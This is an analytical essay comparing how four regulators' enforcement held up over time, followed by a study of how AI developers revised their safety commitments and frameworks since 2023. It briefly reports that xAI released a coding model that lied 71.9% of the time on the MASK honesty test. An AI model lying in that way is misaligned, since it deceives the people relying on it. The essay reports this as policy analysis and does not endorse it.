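Publicity and official reviews can change how firms behave for a few years, but an enforcement system must also keep working through elections, new priorities and long stretches without an accident. Two of the four histories concern American agencies whose leaders a president or cabinet secretary can replace at will. The other two concern Japan's nuclear regulator and Britain's online safety regulator, both of which have legal protection from ministers.

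### US offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the BP-operated well for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, regulated drilling safety. It also sold drilling leases and collected the government's share of the revenue, so an inspector who delayed a well also delayed income that the agency was supposed to collect.

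Within a month of the blowout, the interior secretary announced that he would break up the agency. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety, with the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement responsible for safety. In the meantime the government had stopped deepwater drilling for several months and required offshore firms to adopt safety management systems. The number of inspectors, about 55 at the time of the blowout, roughly doubled over the next few years.

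The break-up dealt with a conflict of interest, but it gave the new bureau no independence from politicians. A presidential commission had recommended a safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term. The secretary instead set up the bureau by administrative order and kept the power to choose its director. Congress passed no major law on offshore safety, so the maximum fine stayed low. In 2010 it was $35,000 a day for each violation, when a deepwater operation could cost $1 million a day. It has since risen little beyond inflation. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

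The main new safety rule took six years, as one would expect from Coffee's account of reform after crises. The well-control rule of April 2016 set standards for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, which had failed at BP's well. It required outside inspectors, approved by the bureau, to verify the equipment. It set a minimum gap between the pressure of the drilling fluid and the pressure at which the surrounding rock would crack.

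A new president ordered a review of the rule a year later, and in May 2019 the bureau revised it. By the bureau's count, 274 of the 342 provisions stayed the same. That count is a poor measure of the change, because firms had no reason to fight provisions that cost them little. The revision ended the bureau's approval of outside inspectors and made it easier for firms to justify a smaller pressure margin, and the bureau expected the changes to save the industry about $1.5 billion over ten years. In August 2023, under another president, the bureau tightened the rule again, with stricter requirements for sealing a well and reporting equipment failures. The rule therefore became looser and then stricter as control of the White House changed, rather than weakening steadily.

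Punishment for the disaster itself lasted longer than the political response. EPA (2014) recorded $1.1 billion in civil penalties for fiscal year 2013, including $1 billion from Transocean, the rig's owner. BP's civil penalty of $5.5 billion became final only in 2016. A 2012 law sent most of this money to the Gulf Coast, and $800 million of Transocean's penalty went into a restoration fund. Politicians from the Gulf states therefore had good reason to want large penalties for the spill, but less reason to want strict inspections of an industry that employed many of their voters.

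By 2026 federal policy strongly favoured drilling. A law passed in July 2025 requires at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf over about 15 years. The inspectors of the resulting wells will work for a department whose leaders favour drilling them.

### Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a problem known elsewhere as regulatory capture.

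Parliament replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Five commissioners run it, each for a five-year term. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The Authority belongs administratively to the environment ministry but makes its own licensing decisions. Its new safety standards of July 2013 applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, so every owner that wanted to restart a reactor had to apply again.

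From the end of 2012 the government wanted reactors restarted, but none ran in Japan between September 2013 and August 2015. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 had restarted by early 2026, and owners had decided to scrap 21, including ten at the two Fukushima plants.

The Authority made several of its hardest decisions long after the accident. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for backup control facilities designed to withstand a terrorist attack, and Kyushu Electric had to shut down a working reactor in March 2020 because its backup facility was not finished. In 2021 the Authority barred TEPCO from loading fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after serious security failures there, and it kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an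 active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

Public fear had eased by then. In February 2023, after energy prices had risen sharply, an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found 51% in favour of restarts, the first majority since the accident. The regulator still said no at Tsuruga, even though the government wanted more nuclear power and much of the public agreed. That makes the decision some of the best evidence in these histories for the theory of independent regulators.

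Politicians could also influence the Authority through appointments, since a ban on dismissal does not protect a commissioner whose term has ended. Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who led its early earthquake reviews, had angered power companies and their allies in parliament. When his term ended in 2014, the government did not reappoint him, and one of the two new commissioners had received money from the nuclear industry.

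In 2023 parliament also changed the limit on reactors' lifetimes. The rules after Fukushima allowed 40 years plus one extension of up to 20. The new law lets owners exclude time a reactor spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews, and it gives the decision on extensions to the economy ministry, which had housed the old regulator. The Authority accepted the change by four votes to one. The majority treated a reactor's lifetime as a question of energy policy, and the Authority kept the power to check old reactors at least every ten years. Akira Ishiwatari, the dissenting commissioner, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

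The slow pace of restarts is a poor measure of the Authority's strictness, because courts and local governors could also hold up a reactor. In March 2016 a court in Otsu blocked two reactors at Takahama that the Authority had approved, after local residents sued, and the owner took a year to overturn the order. Power companies also seek the local governor's consent before a restart. The Authority approved the safety design of two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017, but TEPCO did not restart one until January 2026. That same month Chubu Electric, another power company, admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and the Authority suspended its review of the plant. The Authority had investigated because of an outside tip, so despite its considerable inspection powers it had needed someone else to alert it to the problem.

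### The US Environmental Protection Agency since 2013

Changes of government have shaped the EPA's recent history more than any disaster has. The agency's head never had removal protection, so this year's ruling did not change the head's legal position. Detailed statutes, the courts and a large permanent staff protect the agency instead.

Enforcement was falling long before the current administration. *Lack of Congressional Support Contributes to Two-Decade Low in Civil Cases*, by the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project, gives an average of 4,385 administrative cases concluded each year in 2005–2008, under George W. Bush. The agency handles these cases itself, without going to court. The average fell to 3,118 in Barack Obama's first term, 2,207 in his second, and 1,673 in Donald Trump's first. It barely changed under Joe Biden, at about 1,640. The average had therefore roughly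 halved before Trump first took office, even though the agency's formal independence had not changed.

Money and staff seem to matter more. Dan Farber, a Berkeley law professor, writes in Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* that the agency's enforcement office had about 3,200 staff before the 2008 financial crisis, 2,400 in Trump's first term and 2,700 under Biden.

The fall in inspections since 2013 is harder to measure. EPA counted nearly 18,000 "inspections/evaluations" that year, while Legal Planet gives 11,000 inspections. EPA counted 8,296 on-site inspections in fiscal year 2025, which is 54% below the first figure and 25% below the second. In 2020, EPA also changed how it counts off-site checks, and it advises caution in comparing later years with earlier ones.

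The figures in the table come from EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The fiscal year runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | On-site inspections | Off-site checks | Civil cases concluded | Of these, in court | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,462 | 1,208 | 2,354 | 104 | $7.86 billion |
| 2020 | 3,201 | 4,954 | 1,600 | 84 | $198 million |
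| 2024 | 8,611 | 4,012 | 1,851 | 60 | $1.77 billion |
| 2025 | 8,296 | 5,724 | 2,127 | 49 | $652 million |

The agency emphasises that it concluded more civil cases in 2025 than in any of the previous eight years. It carried out about 14,000 inspections and off-site checks, the second-highest total in a decade, and charged 156 criminal defendants, up from 121. Critics using much of the same data reached the opposite conclusion. *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, compiles 24 measures from the agency's public database for 2005 to 2025. The Initiative is a network of academics and non-profit groups that opposes the administration's environmental policy. On seven of the measures, 2025 was the weakest year, and on another seven only 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was weaker.

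### Why concluded cases rose while inspections fell

A case concluded this year may have begun with an inspection two years ago. In an invented example, an agency opens 200 cases a year and takes 18 months to close each, so it has 300 open at any time. A new government cuts the number of new cases to 100 a year and tells staff to settle quickly. Staff could close 250 cases in the first year, 25% more than before, and still have 150 open. Within a few years the backlog would be gone, and they could close only 100 a year.

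The EPA's air pollution cases show the same delay. In *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, Sellers, Nost and colleagues looked at 947 cases, all with complete records, that the agency concluded in the administration's first year. In 87% of them, the inspection took place before the change of government. Nearly a third of fiscal year 2025 had also passed before the new president took office on 20 January.

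The agency also opened more administrative cases, so the backlog can't be the whole explanation. Sellers and colleagues count 1,319 between late January and the end of November 2025, the most for that period since 2014. Some of these also began with inspections under the previous government, but the type of case had changed too.

Concluded cases rose by 276 in fiscal year 2025. Compliance orders, which require a violator to fix a problem, rose by 264 and penalty orders by only 23, while court cases fell by 11. According to EPA, over 300 of the year's cases concerned inventories of lead water pipes, which water systems had to submit by October 2024. Without them, the total would have fallen slightly. An official can find a missing inventory without leaving the office, which helps explain how the agency concluded more cases with fewer inspections.

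The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* reports a similar pattern between the inauguration and September 2025. Nearly 40% of the administrative cases the agency settled were for violations concerning drinking water standards or plans for preventing industrial accidents. Cases about firms exceeding their pollution limits did not increase.

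These cases still have some value. A family with lead pipes may gain more from a quick order to a water company than from a lawsuit that takes five years. Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds* quotes the agency defending its approach in those terms, saying it was "focused on achieving swift compliance". But a count that gives a missing form the same weight as a refinery's illegal emissions can rise while the agency does less about the most dangerous violations.

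### Fewer lawsuits and smaller penalties

Serious violations usually end up in court, but court cases have become rare. The Environmental Integrity Project found 16 new lawsuits in the administration's first year, 87% fewer than in the first year of Obama's second term. Sellers and colleagues give both 8 and 22 for a slightly shorter period, so the exact number is uncertain, but each figure would be a record low. One reason may be a shortage of lawyers. Inside Climate News cites an analysis that found at least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division had left within a year.

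Total penalties are a poor guide to ordinary enforcement because one case can dominate them. In fiscal year 2025, the truck maker Hino Motors, which had falsified emissions data, accounted for $449 million of the $652 million in penalties. Inside Climate News notes that the government announced the Hino penalty five days before the inauguration. *The Laws Still Exist, the Consequences Don't*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, puts civil penalties at $590 million in settlements filed during the first 19 days of 2025 and $15.1 million in those filed in the following months. The agency replies that 2025 was similar to 2024 if each year's largest penalty is excluded. That adjustment is fair, but the 2025 figure still combines penalties from both administrations. The agency's table also gives the same total, $454.65 million, for 2018 and 2019, so one of those figures is probably a mistake.

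Penalties in typical cases are more informative. Sellers and colleagues found that the median penalty in newly filed administrative cases fell from $5,000 in 2024 to about $2,090 in 2025, the largest drop in 20 years. Among cases the agency opened and settled within the same year, the share with no penalty rose from 18% to 29%. The many cases about missing paperwork, which may deserve small penalties or none, could explain part of these changes.

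Inspections fell unevenly. The EPA's fiscal-year figures show a fall of only 4% in on-site visits. Sellers and colleagues, who counted from the inauguration, found that inspections fell by less than 5% under the Clean Water Act, but by 38% for toxic substances and 41% for lead paint. Their later count, with data to the end of December, put the fall for toxic substances at 35%. States can't make up for that decline because federal law doesn't allow the EPA to delegate enforcement of the Toxic Substances Control Act to them.

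Political direction now reaches quite far into everyday enforcement. *EPA's Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that EPA staff need the agreement of the agency's central enforcement office before they enforce any rule the administration is reconsidering. The rule remains in force, but a company that breaks it may face no consequence. A truly independent agency could refuse such an instruction.

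### Pollution control with a weaker EPA

Farber points out that pollution generally kept falling through the long decline in enforcement. Firms also answer to state regulators, and citizens can sue them under federal law. Firms must report their emissions publicly, so employees, neighbours and lenders can see who is breaking the limits. Farber also suggests that the EPA may have become better at choosing its targets. But these other pressures on firms may weaken if federal enforcement stops almost entirely. Florida's factories improved after the EPA threatened to take over enforcement from the state, and a state has less to fear from an agency with few inspectors and lawyers.

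The first figures for 2026 cover only New Mexico. Capital & Main's *EPA Oil and Gas Enforcement Drops in New Mexico Under Trump* (2026) counted the agency's published inspection reports, information requests and enforcement documents on oil and gas companies there, and found 26 in 2021, ten in 2025 and eight in 2026 up to 4 November. An agency spokesman said that "EPA enforcement has not declined" and that New Mexico was responsible for enforcing air quality rules, but the state's environment department reported fewer joint enforcement actions with the EPA. The counts were in single digits before 2021, so the recent ones look more like a return to the earlier level than a new low.

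Campaigners have responded by trying to make the remaining records easier to use. Legal 500's *Eyes On Environmental Enforcement Provides Online Access To EPA Enforcement Records* (2026) describes a searchable collection of inspection reports that three groups opened in October 2026. One of the groups had obtained the reports through freedom of information requests. The landfill reports alone showed methane above the legal limit at 677 places on 12 sites. But EPA inspectors took those measurements, so campaigners will have much less to publish if inspections stop. The agency can also withhold the records it has. Sellers and colleagues found that it has published no data on individual criminal cases since 2024, so outsiders can't check its claims about those cases.

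### Britain's Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father began to speak about it publicly in January 2019, and the government published plans for a law that April. In 2022, while the bill was stalled, a coroner found that the material had contributed to Molly's death, which brought the case back into the news. Bereaved parents and children's charities campaigned under four prime ministers until the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023.

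The pressure protected some parts of the bill better than others. In November 2022 the government dropped duties on large platforms to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults, after complaints that the duties threatened free speech. It kept the equivalent duties to protect children.

Parliament gave enforcement to Ofcom, which has regulated British broadcasting and telecommunications since 2003. Fees from the firms it regulates pay for most of its work. Ministers appoint its chair and can set strategic priorities, but they can't decide individual cases. In exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to national security, they can also order changes to its codes of practice. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a service.

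The duties on illegal material took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July. The first fines were far below the maximum. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. In November it fined the owner of a site that creates fake nude images £50,000 for lacking age checks, and in December it fined a pornography company, AVS Group, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Ofcom did not fine any of the largest platforms under the Act in 2025. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court, so companies may have paid less than Ofcom fined them.

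Opposition grew once the duties took effect, because millions of adults now had to prove their age to see some websites. More than 500,000 people signed a petition for repeal, and Reform UK, a right-wing party then leading the national polls, promised to abolish the Act if it won power. The government said in July 2025 that it had no plans to repeal the Act. A YouGov poll at about that time found roughly seven in ten people supported the age checks, although many doubted that they would work.

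The government extended the law instead. An act passed in 2025 lets Ofcom require companies to preserve data that a coroner may need after a child's death, and lets ministers give researchers access to platforms' data. Ministers also added encouraging serious self-harm to the list of offences that platforms must act against most actively. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. The same month the House of Lords voted to ban children under 16 from social media, and the government announced a public consultation on the idea.

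Ofcom and the campaigners depend on each other but often disagree. The campaigners keep the law popular and press Ofcom to use it, and Ofcom keeps opening cases even when no child's death is in the news. The charity that Molly's family founded has repeatedly criticised Ofcom's codes as too weak.

The Act survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, but that was an easy test because Labour had wanted a stronger law. A Reform UK government would be a much harder one. Ofcom's independence would stop ministers from dropping a case against a particular company, but not parliament from repealing the Act. If repeal were proposed, the parents and charities would matter more than Ofcom's statutory independence.

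### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Protection from politicians | Public pressure | What lasted | What weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling | None for the safety bureau's head | Intense in 2010, then mostly from industry | Most of the 2016 rule | Outside verification and pressure margins in 2019, with some tightening in 2023 |
| Japanese nuclear power | Fixed terms and parliament's consent | Fear eased, but courts and governors stayed active | Refusals up to 13 years after the accident | The limit on reactor lifetimes |
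| US pollution control | None for the EPA's head | Organised groups, with less attention from the wider public | The statutes, and water inspections | Lawsuits, typical penalties, checks for toxic substances |
| UK online safety | Ministers can't decide cases | Sustained concern about children, and a large campaign for repeal | The whole Act, with additions | Duties about legal material for adults, dropped before it passed |

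Enforcement held up better in Japan and Britain than in the two American cases, which seems to support independence. Changes within each case are more informative, because the country and industry stay the same. The EPA concluded more than twice as many cases a year under Bush as under Biden, although both presidents could dismiss its head. Lack of independence therefore can't explain the long decline, but it can help explain how a new government changed the agency's priorities within months. In Japan, the regulator kept refusing applications as public fear eased, and the losses came through a new law and appointments, neither of which its independence covered.

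Public pressure appears to strengthen laws more than their daily enforcement. British campaigners saved the duties that protect children and won new ones, but the fines so far have been modest. The outcry after Deepwater Horizon led to the breakup of an agency within 18 months, but not to a statute protecting its successor.

Four cases can't establish a general rule about either force. The regulators differ in much more than their independence. Japan's regulator had just seen a disaster force more than 100,000 people from their homes, which could have made any regulator strict. The British case is also short, because Ofcom has enforced the main duties for less than two years. In the earlier invented example, a regime that depended entirely on public attention would still have looked impressive at that stage.

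The agreement between the cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each regulator had an even chance of lasting or weakening, both independent ones would last and both others would weaken one time in 16 by luck. Even that figure assumes that whoever chose the cases didn't know how they turned out, but all four are well known partly because of what happened. A different choice of cases could easily reverse the pattern. Britain's Financial Services Authority, for example, was an independent regulator that did not last.

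## How AI developers' safety commitments have changed since 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, among other things. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House created no way to monitor compliance, so at first the only pressure to comply came from the companies' own staff, outside critics and the risk to their reputations.

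In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 companies. One question was whether a company limited access to its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to staff who needed it. A company scored a point on a question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

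The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

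A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. An average of about 17% could mean that every company protected its weights and one in six published proof, or that only one in six protected them and all of those published proof. Some secrecy about security is also sensible, because the details could help a thief.

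High scores can be misleading too. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. The scores also cover only a single date, so they can't show whether the companies' commitments were weakening.

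### Following each commitment from one version to the next

Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks, described earlier, covered the seven of twelve developers that had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them, affecting about 43% of the 536 commitments in the older versions.

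The table lists nine of the twelve revisions. It omits two xAI revisions that made few changes and one by the South Korean company Naver, whose 2024 framework is public only as a summary.

| Revision | Commitments in older version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2025 to February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
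| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 to April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 2025 to April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Anthropic left only nine of its 69 commitments unchanged in its February 2026 revision. But Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened in their latest revisions, so companies don't always change their commitments in the same direction.

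In these counts, a change to a review date has the same weight as a change to a rule about releasing models. Meta added 57 commitments, but it also replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. The new wording still requires Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level before release, but many readers would consider this change more important than most of the additions.

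### Changes that companies did not announce

Most developers publish an account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu asked what someone who read only that account would learn about each material change:

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
- It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft's list included "adjusting the update cadence", for example, when the company had gone from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve.
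- It is silent if the account doesn't mention it at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has a strict and a lenient version:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's February 2026 revision made 86 material changes, including additions. The company announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The unannounced share is therefore 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they don't (the lenient rate).

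Across the eight revisions for which a developer published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. Both rates exclude xAI's changes because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, if its safety procedures fell behind. In 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", but didn't mention the change in its account of the revision. A narrower promise to pause training remained until 2026. OpenAI weakened a commitment to give outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and didn't include this in its 2025 list of twelve changes.

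Companies were less likely to explain a change when it weakened a commitment than when it strengthened one. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often. The gap on the strict standard depends a good deal on Google DeepMind's latest revision, which included many announced strengthenings. Without that revision, the figures would be about 69% and 59%.

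Unannounced changes make public pressure less effective, because campaigners can't object to a change they haven't noticed. A marked-up copy showing every edit would largely solve this problem, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its revisions, but not for its largest. Zhu checked one of them in full and found that it showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them.

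Developers sometimes also revise a framework without giving it a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had edited its framework to stop covering models that only matched the most capable ones, but still labelled it version 1.1.

### How reliable the silent revision rates are

The lenient rate is much less certain than the strict one. It fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Coders found it hard to tell an announced change from a partly announced one. Two language models that hadn't done the original coding also coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu's announcement codes too rarely to meet the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

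The models that coded the texts were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, and two of the largest revisions in the study were to Anthropic's own frameworks. The results show no sign that this favoured the company, but it is another reason for people to code the texts independently. Zhu has released the material they would need.

Nobody has calculated the same rate for other kinds of safety rules, so 64% might be ordinary. If airlines or chemical companies revised their internal safety manuals in public, their lists of changes might be just as incomplete.

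The study also measures only text, so it can't show whether a company kept up its old practices after weakening a sentence, or dropped a practice that an unchanged sentence still describes.

### Changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could see which commitments had changed and how the changes affected the scores.

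In its February 2025 draft safety framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of what it published. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, saying only that it "may" do so.

Google DeepMind made some similar changes to its framework in September 2025. The company previously said it "will" update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, but now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. The new framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming three councils that could be responsible for decisions. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. These edits lowered the company's scores on monitoring, internal oversight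 and defining acceptable risk.

Stelling and colleagues list only changes that weakened the frameworks, but by Zhu's count the two companies also strengthened 17 commitments in these revisions. Still, replacing "will" with "may" matters more than most edits, because a company that says only that it "may" do something can hardly break that commitment by not doing it.

xAI's August 2025 safety framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its next framework kept a MASK limit, but in June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about whether risks are acceptable. As a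 result, outsiders could no longer use a test score to show that xAI had exceeded its own limit.

Gallagher writes for the newsletter of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies and accuses several companies of breaking their promises. She is therefore giving one side's account, though she also reports the companies' replies.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

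Anthropic openly announced the best-known change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if it couldn't do so. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for changing its safety commitments. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer say the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had become more interested in economic growth and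 competition than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its policy, the company now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

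The argument that one developer pausing alone makes things worse depends on how much its safety research reduces the risk from its rivals. Suppose four developers each add 1 unit of risk a year. If one pauses, the total falls from 4 to 3. But if the other three each add 1.5 units without its safety research, the total rises to 4.5. In this example, pausing alone makes things worse only if losing the research raises each rival's risk by more than a third. The example assumes that a pause would not affect what rivals and governments do.

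In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund question that last assumption. They think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have persuaded others to act. Releasing the model while publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect.

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say the company gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the change worried them less than it worried some other critics.

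Their first reaction was negative, but they became more positive after studying the details. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals. However, Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

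In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless.

The change fits the theory of time inconsistency. In 2023 no model was close to the higher thresholds, so the promise required little of Anthropic. As its models came closer, the promise became much harder to keep, just as it becomes harder to refuse to build a dam once people live on the flood plain. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, described a related problem with the old one. Gallagher quotes him as saying that, because crossing a threshold could force a slowdown, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a company that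 writes the promise, runs the test and bears the consequences of the result has a reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. The clause applies to systems that reach either of the framework's two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI listed the clause among its changes, so Zhu counts it as an announced weakening.

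The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, has made the general case for such flexibility. It argues that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, Stelling and colleagues report. Extra safeguards might also do less good if people can get the same dangerous help from another company's model.

Several developers have clauses that let them match rivals with weaker safeguards, so one company's decision can affect what all the others have promised. Suppose three developers use 10, 8 and 5 safeguards, and each may drop to the level of its least careful rival. All three could end up with 5. If the third developer then drops to 3, the others may follow. A new company that had never promised anything could start the same process. These clauses can therefore reduce safety across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

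Anthropic's new policy could also lead the company to strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor's safeguards are more effective, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. This gives careful companies some influence over their rivals, but a company under commercial pressure could easily claim that the cost is higher.

### When a revision reflects learning

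Companies reply that safety frameworks have to change because the technology is changing fast. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document". Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may find that an early commitment was badly designed, and Williams and Freund think it would be a mistake for the industry to settle on one approach too soon. A framework unrevised since 2023 would not account for models that write and run code for hours on their own.

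The reply is convincing for some changes. Replacing a threshold that is too vague to test may improve safety even if the new version looks weaker. Developers also added many new commitments, some of which may cover things they had not thought of. And if the first frameworks were too ambitious, we would expect some weakening.

But developers who learn from experience should also find places where their first frameworks required too little, yet they weakened about three commitments for every one they strengthened. Learning also doesn't explain why they left so many changes out of their accounts of the revisions. A company can explain what it learned, as Anthropic did at length about its thresholds. Google DeepMind, by contrast, described its capability thresholds as "sharpened" in the revision that removed a numerical example from one of them.

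The timing of a change can help show whether a company made it because it had learned something or because it was convenient. xAI dropped the limit on its honesty test after releasing a model that exceeded it. The company may have learned that the test was unsuitable for that model, or it may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing result. Outsiders can't tell which without a reason they can check, and Zhu found no published account of the revision.

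### What legal duties have changed

Since January 2026, SB 53, the California law described earlier, has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU code calls for signatories to include a list of changes with each update.

These duties haven't clearly made revisions easier to follow. Zhu found a strict silent rate of 60% in three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Neither difference means much, because the revisions were few and came from different companies. The wording of the duties may limit their effect, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing each commitment it changed.

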